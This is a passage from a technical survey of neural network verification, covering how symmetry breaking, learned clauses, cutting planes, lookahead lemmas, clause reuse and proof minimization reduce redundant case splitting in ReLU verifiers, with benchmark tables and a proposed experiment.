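| Dataset | Atoms | Runs solved (of 50), baseline | Runs solved, new rules | Mean seconds, baseline | Mean seconds, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM7 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 514 | 114 |
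| QM7 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 6,369 | 501 |
| QM7 | 6 | 10 | 47 | 21,484 | 4,700 |
| QM7 | 7 | 0 | 49 | none solved | 10,802 |
| QM7 | 8 | 0 | 12 | none solved | 6,606 |
| QM9 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 258 | 167 |
| QM9 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 3,242 | 1,127 |
| QM9 | 6 | 29 | 50 | 12,625 | 1,985 |
| QM9 | 7 | 1 | 49 | 6,210 | 6,586 |
| QM9 | 8 | 0 | 29 | none solved | 17,864 |

The averages include only the runs that finished, so the baseline looks slightly faster for seven atoms in QM9, where it solved only one run, and eight atoms look easier than seven in QM7. For sizes at which every run finished, the new rules made Gurobi between 1.5 and 13 times faster. A second encoding, which multiplies edge variables by node features, gave similar results. With this encoding, Gurobi solved 2 runs for six atoms in QM7 without the new rules and 48 with them.

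These gains come on top of Gurobi's own symmetry handling, which was switched on in all runs.

The rules reduce the number of input graphs the solver has to consider. They do not relate the phases of neurons to one another once the graph is fixed. Zhang and colleagues mention that a satisfiability solver such as Reluplex could use such constraints too, but they tested only Gurobi.

### Symmetry as the property to prove

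Sometimes the symmetry of a network is itself in question. If the two aircraft in a collision-prediction task swap places, the answer should stay the same, but a trained network may not behave that way. Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2022), in *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs*, define the property as

|σ_out(f(x)) − f(σ_in(x))| ≤ M for every x in a given box,

where σ_in permutes the inputs, σ_out permutes the outputs, and M is a tolerance. A verifier can check this with two copies of the network, one for x and one for σ_in(x), but that doubles the number of neurons.

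The method of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues still calculates values for both copies. It avoids splitting cases by keeping track of which neurons in the two copies must have the same sign. The paper only considers permutations, but the same steps work for the reflection of x2 in the toy network, where the property is that y does not change. Let z1 and z2 be the pre-activations for the input (x1, x2), and z1′ and z2′ those for (x1, −x2):

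z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2
z1′ = x1 − x2, z2′ = x1 + x2

The values z1 and z2′ are always equal, so their neurons always have the same phase, as do the neurons of z2 and z1′. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such neurons tied and group them into tie classes. They prove that two neurons are tied only if both are always positive, both are always negative, or one is always the same positive multiple of the other. A program can check these conditions with simple sums, without solving a linear program.

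The next step replaces the exact ReLU with an over-approximation. Within each tie class, the method replaces the inputs with new numbers between −1 and 1, which have to be the same for every neuron in the class. In the toy network this gives

h1 = h2′ = a + b
h2 = h1′ = c − d

where a, b, c and d each lie between −1 and 1. These values can be far from the real ones, and even negative. But h1 + h2 and h1′ + h2′ are both a + b + c − d, so the two outputs are equal. This proves the property without a single case split, although all four neurons are unstable.

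The proof fails if one weight changes slightly. With h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.99·x2), z2′ becomes x1 + 0.99·x2, which is no longer a multiple of z1. For example, z1 is 0.005 and z2′ is −0.005 at x1 = −0.995 and x2 = 1. None of the four neurons are tied any more, so the approximation treats them as independent. It allows the outputs to differ by almost 8, while the real difference is at most 0.02.

The method also works backwards from the output. At each layer, it looks for neuron values that are certain to satisfy the property, and describes them with at most two convex sets. If all reachable values at some layer lie inside these sets, the property holds. Otherwise the method tries to construct a counterexample, and returns "inconclusive" if it cannot. It is therefore sound but incomplete.

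The first experiments used eight hand-built networks that identify the largest of n inputs, for n from 3 to 10. The networks have 21 to 280 neurons. Rotating the inputs by one place should rotate the outputs in the same way. The new method proved this property for all eight networks, in 0.07 to 2.3 seconds each. The verifier Marabou, which received two copies of each network, took 4.8 seconds and 2,046 splits on the smallest and timed out after 100 seconds or more on the others.

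Trained networks gave very different results. The longer preprint with the same title, by Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2021), covers 40 combinations of network and tolerance on the task of finding the largest input. The published paper adds 17 combinations for networks with 33 to 488 neurons that predict whether two craft will collide. Swapping the two craft should not change the prediction.

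| Task | Tool | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest input | New method | 0 | 37 | 3 |
| Largest input | Marabou | 2 | 28 | 10 |
| Collision | New method | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Collision | Marabou | 0 | 8 | 9 |

The new method found counterexamples in several large networks on which Marabou timed out, but it did not prove the property for any trained network. Marabou proved the property in two of the cases that the new method left undecided, taking about 1.3 seconds for each. One likely reason the new method failed to prove it is that training rarely makes two neurons exact multiples of each other, as in the toy network with the weight 0.99.

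Most of these networks are far from symmetric on some inputs. The outputs for the largest-input task should be 0 or 1, so a tolerance of 0.9 permits almost any error, yet most of the networks still violate the symmetry property at that tolerance. For one network with four inputs, the property held at this tolerance on 100.0% of test inputs, but both tools found a counterexample.

A proof of invariance would give a verifier the error bound it needs to copy a result from one half of the input region to the other. But such a proof is only useful if M is small, and the tests found counterexamples for nearly every trained network even when M was large.

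A complete verifier could also use tie classes to reduce the number of phase splits, with one phase variable for each class instead of one for each neuron. In two exactly symmetric copies with n neurons each, that would leave at most 2^n phase combinations instead of 4^n. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the classes only to compute bounds.

### Reusing results for vehicles

If a network controls a vehicle, a verifier has to consider many decisions in a row. It calculates a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle can reach from given starting states within a given time, and checks that this set avoids all obstacles. The physics of a drone is much the same wherever it flies and whichever horizontal direction it takes, so a verifier that has calculated how far the drone may drift while flying 10 metres north can rotate the result for a flight of 10 metres east.

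*Using Symmetry Transformations in Equivariant Dynamical Systems for Their Safety Verification* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and Mitra, 2019) stores reachable sets and uses symmetry to transform them for new starting states. Reusing a set is sound if the transformed old starting states include all the new ones. The paper reports significantly shorter verification times on several benchmarks.

A neural controller can break this symmetry. *SymAR* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) requires that transforming both the vehicle's state and its planned path, for example by rotating them, changes the controller's command in a corresponding way. Its main example is a drone whose network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and chooses between eight commands. The network receives only the difference between the drone's state and the planned path, so moving both by the same distance has no effect. Rotating them can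 have an effect, because the network's training did not force it to treat all directions alike.

Sibai and colleagues solve this problem by transforming the network's inputs and outputs so that the controller as a whole becomes symmetric. The proof applies only to the modified controller, so someone who wants to use the proof for an existing drone would have to make the same change to its software.

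SymAR verifies a vehicle that follows a planned path of many straight segments. It works in three steps:

1. Group the segments that symmetries can map onto one another, and represent each group by a single abstract segment. Its starting states include the transformed starting states of all the segments in the group.
2. Compute a reachable set for the abstract segment and check it against the obstacles near any of the original segments.
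3. If the check fails, divide the group into two halves and try again. If the group has only one segment left, divide the group that the search came from instead.

The third step is necessary because grouping can cause false alarms. Suppose the drone may enter one segment far from the centre of its path, and another segment in the same group has a building close by. The abstract segment combines the off-centre entry with the nearby building, although no real segment has both.

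One test path runs through a city and has 520 segments. Verification without grouping proved the path safe in 288 minutes. Grouping alone took 8 minutes but did not prove the path safe. With grouping and refinement, SymAR proved it safe in 25 minutes.

Sibai and colleagues also report results for SceneChecker, a tool that uses the same kind of grouping and refinement. They compared it with DryVR, the program that SceneChecker itself uses to compute reachable sets. The times for the drone with a neural controller, in minutes, were:

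| Path segments | DryVR alone | SceneChecker, shifts only | SceneChecker, shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 458 | 46 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| 520 | 55 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

Using more symmetry did not always make verification faster. For the path with 520 segments, shifts alone gave seven groups, which SceneChecker did not have to divide further. Adding rotations put all the segments into one group, but SceneChecker then had to divide it six times and ended up with seven groups again.

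These savings come from running fewer reachability computations. Using only shifts, SceneChecker ran 13 for the 520 segments. Each one still has to analyze the whole network, and symmetry doesn't make that easier. The drone's network has no ReLU phases, because its neurons use the smooth function tanh.

The speed and the "safe" answers are not directly comparable with those of a complete verifier. SceneChecker can answer only "safe" or "unknown" because it does not construct counterexamples. DryVR estimates reachable sets from simulations, which gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof.

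### An experiment on phase splits

None of these studies adds lex-leader clauses, mirrored clauses or branch skipping to the phase splits of a complete verifier. It is uncertain whether anyone else has published such a test. The evidence for using symmetry in phase splitting therefore consists of proofs, small examples and experience with other kinds of SAT formula. An experiment with ReLU networks would be much stronger evidence.

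Its first part would not need a new verifier. A program could count how many existing benchmark queries have a symmetry other than the identity. For local robustness queries about photographs, the count is likely to be close to zero. If so, symmetry breaking could help only with other properties or with networks designed to be symmetric.

The second part would need queries with exact symmetry. One candidate is a convolutional network on a ring of pixels, with the same range for every pixel and a property that does not depend on position. For each query, the experimenter could create a control by changing the weights slightly, without changing the answer. The control would have the same size and almost the same bounds, but no symmetry. If symmetry breaking speeds up the original query but not the control, symmetry is very probably the cause.

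The solver could run once without changes, once with lex-leader clauses and once with mirrored clauses. The two kinds of clause need separate runs because combining them can be unsound. A fourth run could use symmetry without referring to phases. On a ring of pixels, any counterexample can be shifted until its brightest pixel is in first place, so the solver can add the linear constraints x1 ≥ x2, x1 ≥ x3 and so on. These constraints shrink the input region, which may tighten the bounds. If this run does as well as the others, there is little reason to use the more complicated methods.

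The most informative measure is the number of cases the solver closes on UNSAT queries, because on SAT queries a solver can finish early by trying the right branch first by chance. The experiment should also record the total time, including the time to find symmetries. A verifier that processes thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU may spend more time comparing branches than it saves by skipping some of them.

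The experiment would also need networks of several sizes, because a speedup on one network would not show how the number of cases grows with size. A ring of n pixels has only n shifts, so if the number of cases grows exponentially without symmetry breaking, it should still grow exponentially with it.

The molecule problem would be a good test of a larger group, since eight atoms can be numbered in 8! = 40,320 ways and the constraints already exist. The experimenter could ask whether any molecule exceeds a threshold, instead of searching for the best one, and use a solver that splits on phases. The experimenter would need to count splits on bonds and splits on phases separately, because the constraints might remove many duplicate graphs but leave just as many phase splits per remaining graph.

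## Redundancy that is not symmetry

A verifier does redundant work when it computes a result that follows from what it has already established. Refuting the mirror image of a refuted case is one example, but a verifier can also do a lot of redundant work on a query that has no symmetry.

With the altered weight, h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.99·x2), and the query y ≥ 2.5, the toy network's only symmetry is the identity. The crude verifier solves four linear programs, one per activation pattern. But if h1 is inactive, then y equals h2, which is at most 1.99. This bound rules out both patterns in which h1 is inactive, so solving a separate linear program for each is redundant.

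Now add the extra neuron h3 = ReLU(x3) again, with x3 between −1 and 1 and output weight 0.1. A solver that splits h3 first and learns nothing builds the three-case tree for h1 and h2 twice. The second tree is redundant because the bounds in the first use only one fact about h3, that it adds at most 0.1 to y, and this is true in both phases.

### Stable neurons and implications between phases

The verifier can remove some redundancy before the search starts. It can delete stable inactive neurons and replace each stable active neuron with the formula for its z in the next layer. Both steps are sound if the bounds on z hold for the whole input region.

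Excluding stable neurons from case splitting can remove most of a network. Fukuda and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in a pair of networks with 2,068 ReLUs in total. On average, 17 neurons were unstable when an eighth of the input values could vary, 83 when half could, and 406 when all could. This reduces the number of conceivable activation patterns from 2^2068 to between about 2^17 and 2^406.

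The phases of unstable neurons can also depend on one another. Consider the neurons ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 + 0.99·x2 − 0.5), with both inputs between −1 and 1. If the second is active, then x1 + 0.99·x2 is at least 0.5, so x1 + x2 is at least 0.49 and the first is active too. This implication is the clause p1 ∨ ¬p2, and it excludes a quarter of all patterns. A verifier can find it by fixing the phase of one neuron and recomputing the bounds of the other.

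The verifier Venus (2020) added constraints of this kind to its search. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) compared Venus's successor, Venus2, with β-CROWN on five image classifiers. Venus2 proved more properties on two of them and fewer on three. The paper compared whole tools on different hardware, so its results do not show how much the implications contributed.

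### Clauses and cuts from refuted cases

NeuralSAT learns a clause whenever it refutes a case. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the network

h1 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h2 − h1 − 1,

where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. The query is whether y can be positive. NeuralSAT first tries h2 inactive, which gives y ≤ −1, and learns that h2 must be active. This means x1 + x2 ≥ 1, which makes z1 at least 0.5, so h1 is active as well. With both phases fixed, the linear constraints have no solution. The solver has examined two cases instead of four, although the query has no symmetry except the identity.

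NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time: it drops all its decisions, keeps the learned clauses, and splits in a different order. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together let it verify 53% more problems on one difficult benchmark. DeepCDCL, a verifier from 2024, also applies conflict-driven clause learning to networks.

A clause has no effect on the search until all but one of its literals are false. Zhou and colleagues turn refuted cases into linear inequalities, called cuts, which can tighten bounds earlier. Let A be the set of neurons fixed as active in a refuted case and I the set fixed as inactive. If p is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the cut is

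(sum of p over A) − (sum of p over I) ≤ |A| − 1.

Only the refuted combination of phases violates this inequality.

In the altered toy network, the case with both neurons active has y ≤ 2.01, so it is impossible under the query and gives the cut p1 + p2 ≤ 1. The big-M encoding has h1 ≤ 2·p1 and h2 ≤ 1.99·p2, even while the solver allows fractional values of p. Hence

y ≤ 2·p1 + 1.99·p2 ≤ 2,

which closes all the remaining cases at once. The clause ¬p1 ∨ ¬p2 contains the same information, but it would do nothing until the solver fixed one of the two phases.

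Most cuts are less useful at first. Suppose the solver splits h3 first in the larger example and refutes the case "h3 active, h1 inactive". The resulting cut rules out this combination of phases. In the other half of the tree h3 is inactive, so the cut already holds there and excludes nothing. The same problem affects every cut that lists all the phases of a refuted case, because any two branches of a search tree assign opposite phases to at least one neuron. Zhou and colleagues found that such cuts do not help in the tree they come from.

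Their method, BICCOS, therefore shortens each cut in three steps:

1. Give each fixed phase a score for how much the bound improved when the search fixed it.
2. Drop some of the phases with the lowest scores, but keep every phase that has a nonzero multiplier in the current bound.
3. Recompute the bound with only the remaining phases. If it still refutes the case, the shorter cut is valid, and the method tries to shorten it further.

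In the example, fixing h3 did not improve the bound, so BICCOS could drop it. With only h1 fixed as inactive, y is at most 1.99 + 0.1 = 2.09, which still refutes the case. The new cut requires h1 to be active, and it applies in both halves of the tree.

Each phase dropped from a cut doubles the number of patterns the cut excludes. A shorter cut is also less likely to be satisfied already in another branch. BICCOS therefore explores the tree level by level rather than depth first, because cases near the top have fewer fixed phases and so yield shorter cuts. Before the main search, it also grows several small trees with different first splits. A cut from one tree can be useful in another even if it is not shortened, because the trees split on different neurons.

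BICCOS is part of α,β-CROWN. On a 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark, it raised the number of proved instances from 119 to 125, out of at most 168 that could be true. On TinyImageNet, the number rose from 135 to 140, out of at most 157. The gain was larger on the CNN-B-Adv network, where β-CROWN proved robustness for 47.5% of the test images and the upper limit was 65%. Shortened cuts raised the proved share to 52%, the extra trees raised it to 52.5%, and a version that could also use cuts from a mixed-integer solver reached 54.5%.

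### Lookahead lemmas

A refuted case provides information only after the solver has refuted it. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for facts about phases in advance. Their method fixes each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, and runs a quick bound computation each time. If the computation rules out one phase, the neuron must have the other. If fixing a phase makes another neuron stable, the method records an implication. These facts hold for the whole query as long as the bound computation is sound.

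A SAT solver stores these facts and checks them at every new case, which takes almost no time compared with computing bounds. The method repeats the probing when the search has established new phases for the whole query and has no decisions in force, because the tighter bounds may reveal more implications.

The implications also help to shorten clauses. Suppose the solver has refuted the case

a active, b active, c inactive, d active.

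If "a active" implies "b active", then b is redundant and the solver can drop it from the clause. If "a active" also implies "e active", while "d active" implies "e inactive", then a and d cannot both be active, whether or not c is active. The final clause, ¬a ∨ ¬d, excludes a quarter of all activation patterns, while the original four-literal clause excluded a sixteenth.

When following such implications alone leads to a contradiction, at most two phases from the original case cause it. Each implied phase has a single cause, so the solver can trace "e active" back to one starting phase and "e inactive" back to another. If the implications don't lead to a contradiction, the method adds the case's phases one at a time, starting with those that tightened bounds the most during probing. It recomputes the bounds after each addition and stops once the phases added so far are impossible together.

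Davis and Wu tested the method in two tools that already learned from refuted cases. α,β-CROWN used BICCOS, and Marabou used PICID, which finds the phases responsible for a contradiction from the weighted sum of inequalities that proves it. The table gives the number of properties proved and the number of timeouts:

| Tool | Benchmark | Proved before | Proved with lemmas | Timeouts before | Timeouts with lemmas |
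|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou | MNIST (digits) | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
| Marabou | SafeNLP (sentences) | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 9 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 18 | 16 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 35 | 33 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 26 | 22 |

The gains are much larger in Marabou, which is the slower tool. On SafeNLP, however, Marabou found fewer counterexamples with the lemmas (575) than without them (596). Davis and Wu attribute this to the changed search order, which can postpone a case that contains a counterexample. This could not happen in α,β-CROWN, because a separate attack found every counterexample before the search began.

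Shorter clauses may explain only part of the improvement in Marabou. On ACAS Xu, Marabou tried to shorten clauses in only 27 instances. In 147 instances, it compared the bounds from the two phases of each neuron, which tightened an average of 733 bounds per instance. The check against stored implications closed about 1% of the cases it examined. Probing took 2.6% of the total time on ACAS Xu and 19.2% on MNIST.

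### Carrying conflicts over to the next query

Users often run many similar verification queries on one network. For example, they can use binary search to find the largest δ for which the network is locally robust at an input, with one query for each δ tried. Most tools start each query from scratch.

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse learned clauses when the new query refines the old one, meaning that both concern the same network, the new input region lies inside the old one, and every output that violates the new property also violates the old one. Reuse is sound because a counterexample to the new query with the phases a clause forbids would also be a counterexample to the old query with those phases, and the verifier has already proved that none exists.

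Whether a clause is valid depends on both the input region and the output region. In the altered toy network, the query y ≥ 2.5 produces the clause "h1 is active". The clause remains valid for y ≥ 2.6 or for a smaller input box, but not for y ≥ 1.5, because y can reach 1.99 while h1 is inactive.

In the search for δ, a query can reuse clauses only from queries with a larger δ. Suppose the verifier finds a counterexample for δ = 0.1 and then proves robustness for δ = 0.05. The next query, for δ = 0.075, can use clauses from the first query but not from the second. The verifier can reuse clauses even from a query that timed out, since every clause learned before the timeout is still valid.

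Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tested it on three tasks. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the average time to find the largest δ fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds (a 1.35× speedup), and Marabou finished on 185 images instead of 160. The second task was a set of 491 queries about a neural controller for docking spacecraft, in which Marabou halved the input region whenever it ran out of time. Both halves inherited the original region's clauses, and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds (a 1.92× speedup).

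The third task was to find a small set of pixels that determines a network's label for a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. For those images, reuse mainly made the sets shrink sooner. Their final size barely changed, averaging 844 pixels with reuse and 849 without.

Inherited clauses rarely closed a case or fixed a phase in any of the three tasks. In the search for δ, the verifier recorded an average of 107 clauses per image, but they did so only about eight times. These few uses still had a measurable effect, perhaps because a single one near the top of a tree can spare the verifier from searching a large subtree.

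Two similar images usually do not meet the refinement condition, because neither input box contains the other. A verifier could instead start with a larger box that contains both. If the two queries also have the same violating outputs, any clause it learns there is valid for both images. But more neurons are unstable in the larger box, so the bounds are weaker and the verifier may learn little. The verifier can also share results at an inner layer. If it has proved that a certain set of values at that layer always leads to safe outputs, it can stop analysing a new image once it shows that the image's input box produces only values in that set.

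Changing the network is harder, because a different weight can make a refuted case possible. Elsaleh and colleagues mention IVAN, an older method that reuses successful case splits on a modified network. This is safe because the splits are only a starting point, and the verifier must still prove every case.

### Splitting on differences between two copies

Properties such as global robustness compare two runs of one network. A verifier that splits on the neuron phases in both runs may do more work than necessary, because it only needs to determine how far apart the outputs are.

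Let z and z′ be the pre-activations of the same neuron in the two copies, let h and h′ be the corresponding outputs, and write Δz = z − z′ and Δh = h − h′. Whatever the two phases are, Δh lies between 0 and Δz if Δz is positive, and between Δz and 0 if Δz is negative. SABRE, the method of Fukuda and colleagues, therefore splits on the sign of Δz. If Δz ranges from −a to a, the relaxation before the split allows any Δh between −a/2 and a/2 at Δz = 0. After the split, it allows only the correct value, Δh = 0.

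Fukuda and colleagues compared SABRE with two methods that split on individual phases. Both score neurons by how much a split is likely to improve the bound, but only one of them takes the differences into account in its scores. All three start from RaVeN, a verifier that does not split cases. The table gives the number of properties that RaVeN proved and the number of further instances that each method solved:

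| Benchmark | Instances | RaVeN | Phase splits | Phase splits with difference scores | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 9 | 67 |
| MNIST, dense | 156 | 31 | 23 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR | 158 | 10 | 28 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 23 | 33 |

SABRE's advantage does not depend only on choosing good neurons. On ACAS Xu, a version of SABRE that picked differences at random solved 44 instances, while the better of the two phase-splitting methods solved 12.

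CIFAR is the exception, mainly when the two inputs must be very close together. With a maximum distance of 1/256 per pixel value, SABRE solved 5 instances and each of the other methods solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and each of the others solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on the differences helps less when they are small. They also note that the CIFAR network has many more unstable neurons than the other convolutional networks, so each split improves the bound only slightly.

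SABRE is incomplete, because knowing the sign of every difference does not determine the outputs. For example, a network with two identical neurons ReLU(x), where x is between −1 and 1, and output weights 1 and −1 always outputs 0. But if x is larger than x′ by some small ε, the relaxation allows each Δh to be anything from 0 to ε, so the outputs seem to differ by as much as ε. Further splits on differences cannot improve this. Splitting on the phases as well would restore completeness, but the current version of SABRE does not do so.

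### Lemmas that the proof does not need

Verifiers also derive facts that turn out to be useless. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* measures this for bound-tightening lemmas in Marabou. Such a lemma uses a ReLU to improve a bound. For example, if z is known to be at most 7 and h = ReLU(z) is at most 5, the lemma lowers the bound on z to 5.

When Marabou closes a case, the proof is a weighted sum of inequalities that gives a contradiction. The minimization method finds the lemmas that supplied the bounds in that sum, traces back through all the earlier lemmas they depended on, and deletes the rest. It then uses any slack in the sum to drop more lemmas. For example, if the contradiction only requires a number to be negative and the number is −2, the method can drop a lemma whose removal raises it to −1.

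Across six benchmarks, this made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average. For ACAS Xu, the average number of steps fell from 302,021 to 52,890. The step counts include the closed cases, which the method never deletes, so the share of unnecessary lemmas is at least as high as the reduction in proof size. They exclude conflict clauses, and the share of useless clauses could be quite different.

A solver cannot save all this work because it can identify the lemmas it needs only after closing the case. Some lemmas that do not appear in the final proof may also have helped it choose good splits. The variant of minimization that considers the whole proof made verification 7% to 20% slower on some benchmarks. Minimization mainly helps because proofs take 30% to 88% less time to check and the solver needs less memory. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries without minimization and on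 none with the dependency check alone, which also raised the number of properties it proved from 82 to 107.

### Savings on irregular networks

All these methods work on networks with irregular weights. Changing a weight from 1 to 0.99 removed the symmetry of the toy network, but a bound that refutes a case is just as useful after the change. But the gains in running time are often modest. A speedup of 1.92 times is slightly less than the factor of two a single reflection could save at best.

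Redundancy can also be exponential without any symmetry. One example is a network that adds the outputs of 20 copies of the altered toy network. Each copy has its own two inputs and a different number between 0.99 and 1 in place of 0.99. No two copies match, so the query has no symmetry except the identity. The total output y is always below 40.2, so the query y ≥ 40.7 is UNSAT.

A solver that uses phase splits and the triangle relaxation still has to close at least 3^20 cases. The proof for the symmetric copies also works here, with slightly smaller numbers. If a case allows two patterns in which every copy has an active neuron, the triangle relaxation allows one copy to contribute at least 2.99 and each of the other 19 at least 1.99. The total can then reach 40.8, so the solver cannot close the case.

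Again, bounding each copy separately takes only 60 cases. This saving arises because the copies do not interact, not because of symmetry. In a trained network, most neurons share inputs and feed into the same later neurons, so a verifier usually cannot divide the problem so neatly.

None of these methods guarantees polynomial running time on general queries, because the hardness result for queries without symmetry applies to every algorithm, including those that learn clauses. Lookahead, for example, probes 2n phases when there are n unstable neurons and finds at most 2n(n − 1) implications, counting an implication and its contrapositive as one. A SAT solver can check clauses with at most two literals in polynomial time, so if these implications alone were always enough to refute an UNSAT query, verification would be in P. Unless P = NP, there are therefore UNSAT queries that the implications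 cannot refute, and the solver has to go back to splitting cases on those.
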